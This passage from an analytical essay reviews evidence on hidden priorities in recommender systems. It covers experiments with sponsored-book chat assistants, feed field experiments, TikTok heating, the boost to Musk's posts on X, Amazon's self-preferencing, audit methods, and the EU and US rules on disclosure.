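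These participants also had nothing at stake in their answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses a design much closer to the bookshop example. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a real catalogue of Kindle titles and each chose one to receive afterwards.

The five conditions range from transparent advertising to fully covert persuasion. One group used a search page that moved sponsored books up the list. Another talked to a chat assistant that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and a third talked to an assistant that argued for them. Comparing these two assistant groups separates the effect of higher placement from that of a sales pitch, which a study of ordinary rankings can't do.

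The experiments measure three things:

- Persuasion: whether the reader chooses a sponsored book.
- Sales: whether the reader would keep the chosen book instead of taking $1 in cash.
- Detection: of the books that the reader identifies as promoted, the share that really were sponsored. Readers who report no bias score zero.

The researchers also told readers about the sponsored products and had them choose again. This directly tests late disclosure, because each reader's second choice can be compared with the first.

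The cash offer is a useful check that readers want the book at all, but it gives little evidence of whether the steering left them worse off. If the assistant persuades a reader to choose a romance worth $3 to them, when they would otherwise have found a crime novel worth $5, they will still turn down the dollar, even though they are $2 worse off.

The detection score also needs a baseline. If a fifth of the books on display were sponsored, a reader who suspected bias and named books at random would score 20% on average. A reader who correctly suspected that the assistant was promoting certain books, but named the wrong ones, would score zero, the same as a reader who suspected nothing.

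All three measures come before anyone has read the book. They cover choice, expected value and awareness, but can't show a change in taste. To test for such a change, the researchers could offer the same readers another free book a few weeks later, from a list in random order.

### Real feeds

Field experiments on social media last longer and use people's own accounts. Their results on attitudes are mixed. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) contrasts two of the main experiments.

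During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds with newest first. This changed what people saw, but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed.

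Li and Gao summarise two more experiments with a similar contrast. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced content from like-minded sources in Facebook users' feeds and found no measurable change in attitudes. Levy (2021) found that changes in the news people saw through their feeds altered their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own political side than the other.

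Clementson takes the difference between the Facebook and X results to mean that persuasion varies between platforms, populations and times. This seems right, and timing may matter a lot. Many Americans had firm views by the autumn of 2020, and firm views are harder to move, as the smaller effects for familiar candidates in the search experiments suggest. The X result is a reason not to assume that feeds never change opinions, but only "some political opinions" detectably moved. An experiment that finds no measurable change could still have missed small effects, or large effects on a few people.

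These experiments also do not isolate the effect of a hidden priority, because switching to a chronological feed removes the entire ranking, including its predictions of what each person wants to see. An opinion could change because the algorithm favours one side, or because it shows people more of whatever they already engage with. To test a particular priority, such as X's bonus for mutual followers, a platform would have to switch off only that priority.

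The strongest case for a lasting effect of feed ranking may be that it affects readers indirectly, by changing what people post. Clementson argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn which ones spread, and this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. An experiment that assigns individual users to different feeds will miss most of this effect, because both groups see posts by people who have adapted to the same algorithm. Measuring it would require applying different rankings to whole markets that share few authors and readers, and following them long enough for the authors to adapt.

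## Records of hidden priorities on real platforms, and the duty to disclose

Leaked documents, court records and outside measurements show that platforms have promoted hand-picked videos, their owner's posts and their own products, usually without telling users. This evidence is strongest about what users were shown. It sometimes also reveals the operator's motive, which an experiment with an invented recommender can't do. None of it measures whether users' tastes changed.

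### Videos that TikTok staff promote

In January 2023, Forbes reported that TikTok staff could manually push a video into people's feeds until it reached a target number of views, a practice they called "heating". TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* summarises the report, which drew on internal documents and company sources. Staff used heating to attract influencers and brands that TikTok wanted as partners. Some also broke company rules by heating their own or their spouses' accounts.

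A TikTok spokesperson said the company promotes some videos to make feeds more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. The company told eMarketer that these videos make up about 0.002% of videos in the main feed (*TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven*, 2023). According to the internal documents, heated videos account for 1–2% of all daily views.

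The figures could both be true if 0.002% of videos get 1–2% of the views. The average heated video would then get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. But if TikTok meant 0.002% of what people see, the figures contradict each other. For someone who watches 200 videos a day, 1–2% would be two to four heated videos.

In *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, described heating and its opposite, "filtering", as ways to advance TikTok's "commercial or other goals". TikTok told the court that a person reviews each video before the company promotes it.

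The state of Kentucky alleges a broader priority in a lawsuit, claiming that TikTok changed its algorithm after an internal report found too many "not attractive" people in the main feed, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes old documents out of context, TheBlaze reports. TikTok has confirmed heating, but Kentucky's claim remains an allegation.

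### The owner's posts on X

In February 2023, Elon Musk, the owner of Twitter (now X), posted on the platform about the Super Bowl. His post got about 9.1 million impressions, while a similar one from President Joe Biden got nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on documents and interviews with insiders, reports that about 80 people worked on the problem. By the next afternoon, the ranking code was multiplying the score of Musk's posts by 1,000. His posts were also exempt from the rules that normally stop one account from flooding the feed.

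This boost multiplied a post's score by 1,000, so predicted fit hardly mattered. It was so strong that users quickly noticed Musk's posts had taken over their feeds. Platformer reports that the company then lowered the factor but kept a boost.

Musk first joked about the episode and promised "adjustments" to the algorithm. Later that week he called the report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). He said six months of views and likes, relative to his follower count, disproved the report, and that a bug had briefly made replies too prominent. The reporters stood by their story. Musk's figures are a weak rebuttal unless they show the few days in question separately.

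The evidence of a boost in 2024 is much weaker. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures before and after he endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July. The last column below is calculated from their figures:

| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's rise relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | +34% |
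| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

Graham and Andrejevic emphasise the rise in reposts and likes, but Musk's largest gain relative to the other accounts was in views. A ranking boost would tend to produce this pattern, because it shows posts to more people without making the posts more likeable. But Musk endorsed Trump just after someone tried to assassinate Trump, so public interest in Musk's posts may have risen anyway. Graham and Andrejevic accept that they can't be sure of the cause without inside access.

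In October 2024, Fortune set up 12 test accounts that didn't follow Musk and used each one for five minutes a day over five days. Hays (2024), in *Elon Musk's tweets about politics appear in X users' feeds*, reports that Musk's posts appeared in about 90% of the sessions. Two former employees thought this was almost certainly deliberate. X didn't respond to Hays or to questions about Graham and Andrejevic's research.

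However, eight of the 12 accounts saw no posts from Musk on the first day. This doesn't fit a fixed boost like the one in 2023, which should have affected every feed from the start. Hays also reports that the number of Musk's posts shown to one account more than doubled after "not interested in Elon Musk" was selected. But his posts were increasing on nearly all the accounts, so the increase may be unrelated to that choice.

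### Posts with links

A hidden priority can also push items down. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) looked for this on X using view counts from about 35 million posts on the 2024 US election and 4.3 million on military aid to Ukraine. Their visibility score adjusts for the author's popularity.

In the election data, the median score of posts with links to other websites was about a quarter of that of posts without links. In the Ukraine data, it was about an eighth. The difference didn't depend on the linked site's politics or reliability, which would fit a commercial motive to keep people on X.

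Galeazzi and colleagues can't prove that X had a rule against links, although they consider other explanations unlikely. It seems quite plausible, though, that a system that ranks posts by predicted likes and replies could learn to push links down without such a rule, because people who leave to read an article may be less likely to reply.

Their comparisons of individual accounts are harder to interpret. The Kyiv Independent's median score was about 12 times that of the Russian state outlet RT, but EU sanctions against RT could explain part of the gap. Trump's score was about four times Kamala Harris's. They found no systematic penalty against whole political communities.

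### Amazon's own products

Self-preferencing means ranking one's own products above similar products from other sellers. *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) summarises a study by Waldfogel of more than 8 million Amazon search results. On average, Amazon's own products ranked 24 places higher than similar ones from other sellers.

A change in rank is hard to convert into sales because the result depends on the assumed choice rule. Moving from 25th to first makes a product about 13 times as likely to be picked under the rule that weights the nth place by n^(−0.8), and almost 17 million times as likely under the rule with α = 2.

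The gap in rank could have innocent causes, such as faster delivery. Garcia Pires and colleagues also note that a platform knows its own ranking rules and can give its products unusually complete descriptions, which helps a content-based recommender find them. But Waldfogel found that Amazon's advantage shrank after the European Commission designated the company a "gatekeeper" in September 2023. This is better evidence of a deliberate priority than the gap itself, because Amazon's products presumably didn't get worse at the same time.

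Jürgensmeier and Skiera, however, measured a product's total exposure on Amazon, including carousels and notifications as well as search results, and found little evidence of systematic self-preferencing in three countries. Their surveys also suggested that shoppers might not buy differently even if the practice were more visible.

Amazon has reached a settlement with the EU over favouring its own offers in the "Buy Box", which selects one seller's offer as the default. It also faces litigation in the US. Research on the practice covers rankings, exposure, purchases and the effects on other sellers, but doesn't seem to cover whether shoppers came to like Amazon's brands more.

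### Fifteen reasons to depart from independent advice

These cases involve quite different motives. The fifteen objectives that Franck and Peitz set against independent advice show how wide the range is:

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value | Earning from other sellers' transactions; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more from users; sponsorship; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
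| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making users depend on the platform's ecosystem; preserving the platform's position as a gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Amazon's own products fit the first group, and heating a video to win over an influencer fits the second. Garcia Pires and colleagues describe another example of protecting a gateway, in which travel sites ranked hotels lower if they charged less on a rival site. The boost to Musk's posts in 2023 is harder to classify. Political influence is an obvious possible motive, but the post that prompted the boost was about football. Vanity is another possible motive, but the taxonomy has no category for it.

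X could push links down to keep users on the site, reduce spam or weaken competitors, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the ranking alone. Leaks are valuable because they can provide evidence of motive. Platformer's sources described what Musk wanted, which nobody could have inferred from view counts.

Some hidden priorities are meant to protect the public. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its feed to slow the spread of inflammatory and misleading posts. Szymielewicz, in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, says that outsiders still know very little about the changes or their effects. The changes also complicate the experiment that compared Facebook's usual ranking with a chronological feed during that election, because they may have made that ranking different from normal.

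Few of these objectives require people's tastes to change. Persuasion and ideological influence are the clearest exceptions. A company that wants steady engagement might also benefit if people's tastes became more predictable, and one study has looked for signs of this at Amazon.

### Has Amazon made tastes harder to change?

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to ask whether Amazon's recommender had made it harder for readers to change their preferences. The study uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, introduced as a stand-in for the effort a user must make before a system recognises a change in their preferences. The calculation has four steps:

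1. For each period, score the reader's interest in a category by adding up their star ratings, each multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 for how well the book fits the category.
2. Set an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below the reader's recent average score.
3. Find a stretch of time in which the reader's score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one.
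4. Add up the scores in between. The total is the barrier.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a reader's thresholds for thrillers are fixed at 12 and 4. If the reader's scores are 13, 10, 7, 5 and 3, the barrier is 10 + 7 + 5 = 22. A reader whose scores are 13, 10 and 3 has a barrier of only 10, because they changed faster.

Rystrøm calculated about 85,000 barriers for just over 50,000 users. After allowing for how many books people rated, the average barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the 20 years. The estimate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

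The sample is much less convincing. The study covers only about 0.3% of the full dataset's roughly 15 million users. The paper puts the share at 0.1%, apparently because it divides by the number of ratings instead of users. Rystrøm included only people with more than 20 ratings, and warns that the results apply to these very active users, not to Amazon's customers in general.

The measure also excludes people based on the outcome it is meant to study. A reader who never drops below the lower threshold has no measured barrier, so anyone a recommender trapped completely in thrillers would be missing from the data. A reader who goes straight from 13 to 3 has no measured barrier either. The average barrier could therefore rise because leaving had become easier, if hesitant readers who would once have stayed with thrillers began to leave slowly and entered the sample with high barriers.

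Another problem is that the barrier is a sum of star ratings. If everyone gave ratings 10% higher, such as 4.4 stars instead of 4, every barrier would rise by 10%, although nobody would find it harder to change. Adjusting for the number of ratings doesn't remove this effect.

The study also does not observe any recommendations. Rystrøm notes that Amazon's system probably learns mainly from purchases and browsing, and that ratings give only an indirect view of it. The data include no comparable bookseller without a recommender, and few observations from Amazon's early years. A comparison group can matter a lot. On the film site MovieLens, Nguyen and colleagues found that the content people saw became slightly less diverse over time, but the decline was smaller for people who followed the recommendations.

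Rystrøm's study shows a trend in how active reviewers' ratings change. The recommender is one of several possible causes, and Rystrøm accepts that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

### How outsiders can detect a hidden priority

Heating and the 2023 boost to Musk's posts became public through insiders who talked to journalists, not through an audit. Outsiders have several methods for detecting hidden priorities, but each needs a substitute for the benchmark ranking.

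Researchers often use test accounts, also called sock puppets, to audit platforms. They give each account a set of interests and record what the platform shows it. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 accounts on X, divided into left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and neutral groups, and collected more than 9 million posts over six weeks around the US election. Many earlier audits of X had used fewer than ten accounts.

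Comparing accounts works well if the platform treats users differently, but it can't reveal a priority that applies to everyone, because the boost is the same in every account's feed. A researcher who suspects such a priority has to compare items instead, for example by checking whether Musk's posts appear more often than posts with similar engagement from accounts of similar size.

Test accounts may also behave unlike people. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) therefore audited X with real users, comparing its algorithmic and chronological timelines and asking users what they thought of each. People can also donate their own records to researchers, who can then survey them about their tastes, so donated data could be especially useful for studying preferences. But volunteers may be unusual, and their records don't show what they would have seen under another ranking.

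Published code can reveal a priority directly. When Twitter released part of its ranking code in March 2023, the first proposed change was to reduce a boost for verified users. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP, a centre that studies social media and politics, points out that key parameters were missing or vague. X's January 2026 release had similar gaps. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, it showed that replies counted in a post's favour and blocks counted against it, but not by how much. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said this wasn't the kind of transparency they needed.

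Later code did include weights, so outsiders could work out the size of the bonus for mutual followers. But even complete code doesn't prove that the company is running that version, and a boost for one account could be stored in a separate settings file.

Another approach is to infer the recommender from what users do. Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations*, start with a list of candidate recommenders. For each one, they simulate what users would have seen and train a model to predict what those users did next. The candidate that gives the most accurate predictions is the most likely explanation.

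They tested this on simulated behaviour in a network of academic authors. When the true recommender was LightGCN, the prediction error was 0.09 for LightGCN, 0.15 for a similar recommender called NAIS and 0.43 with no recommender. The method clearly detected a recommender, but it was less clear which one, because the gap between LightGCN and NAIS was about as large as the variation between test runs. The method can only choose from the list, so a researcher would have to suspect a hidden bonus for romances and include it as a candidate in order to find it.

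The most direct way to find hidden priorities is to examine the platform's own records. A researcher who had every item's score could reconstruct the benchmark ranking. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to access some internal data to study systemic risks. Szymielewicz describes both this system and the Act's requirement for independent audits as still in their infancy.

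### The 279.5% yardstick

Regulators who find a hidden priority also need a way to judge its effect. The 279.5% increase in taste shift that Mondragón Briseño's thesis offers them would be a poor benchmark, even if the simulation were realistic.

A percentage increase depends heavily on the starting point. The priority added about 7.2 percentage points to a benchmark shift of 2.58%. The same addition would have been a 721% increase on a benchmark shift of 1%, but a 144% increase on one of 5%. A platform could therefore get a better score by making its ordinary recommendations less stable.

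The figure also comes from an extreme case, in which thrillers probably filled the whole list. On TikTok, by contrast, heated videos make up 1–2% of views. Almost any real priority would look mild next to the extreme case, and a company could present that as proof of safety. The thesis does not identify any level of shift at which harm begins.

Franck and Peitz separate four questions that investigators must answer: how visible each item is and how this affects choices, what the right comparison is, why the platform treats items differently, and whether this causes the suspected harm. A single percentage isn't enough to answer all four, but the thesis's comparison of rankings with and without the priority is still useful. A regulator could ask a platform to switch the priority off for a random group of users and to report the effects on exposure, choices and later tastes separately.

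### What the law requires

EU law has no single rule on hidden priorities. The most relevant provisions are these:

| Provision | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and any options users have to change them. |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms must offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. |
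| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms must label advertisements and say who paid for them. |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Annex I | Traders may not show search results without clearly disclosing payments for a higher ranking. |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Designated gatekeepers may not rank their own products and services above similar ones from others, and must rank on fair and transparent terms. |
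| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Nobody may sell or use AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. |

These rules leave gaps. Article 27 covers only the main parameters, so a platform could argue that it doesn't have to disclose a manual boost for 0.002% of videos. Article 38 requires a version without profiling, but that version could still favour certain posts. Boosting the owner's posts by a factor of 1,000, for example, requires no information about the user. Szymielewicz adds that these alternative feeds are usually chronological or based on popularity, and that few people choose them.

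The rules on paid promotion don't cover content that a platform promotes for its own reasons. eMarketer asked whether labels like those on sponsored posts could also mark videos that staff have promoted. Article 26 doesn't require such labels if nobody has paid.

Suppose an online bookshop secretly promotes romances because they have higher profit margins. If it sells only its own stock, it isn't an "online platform" under the Digital Services Act, which covers services that publish material on their users' behalf. Rules on paid placement don't apply because no publisher has paid, and rules for gatekeepers probably don't apply because the shop is unlikely to be one. The AI Act's ban probably wouldn't apply either, because buying an unsuitable novel isn't significant harm. That leaves general consumer law, which forbids misleading omissions but doesn't specifically mention this practice.

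Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. Szymielewicz argues that ranking by engagement could break this rule if it exploits impulsive clicks and gives people no good way to say what they really want. This reading is untested, and a ranking formula may not count as part of an interface.

Szymielewicz says enforcement of the Act's rules on systemic risks has been cautious so far. The main exception is the European Commission's investigation of how TikTok handled risks around Romania's 2024 presidential election.

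None of these EU provisions requires proof that people's preferences changed. The AI Act comes closest, but its test is about behaviour and harm. A regulator can therefore act against an undisclosed payment or self-preferencing without settling whether hidden priorities change people's preferences.

The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 27. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and CSMaP reports a suggestion that it might require X to label posts as advertisements if users paid to boost them. States can sue under their own laws, as Kentucky has. Broader rules on ranking are difficult because courts have treated some decisions about what to show as constitutionally protected speech. In the TikTok case, the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, partly because of the risk of covert manipulation by China.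 It also held that disclosure couldn't remedy this harm, as quoted in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risks of data collection, so the case doesn't settle what an American company must disclose about its own ranking.
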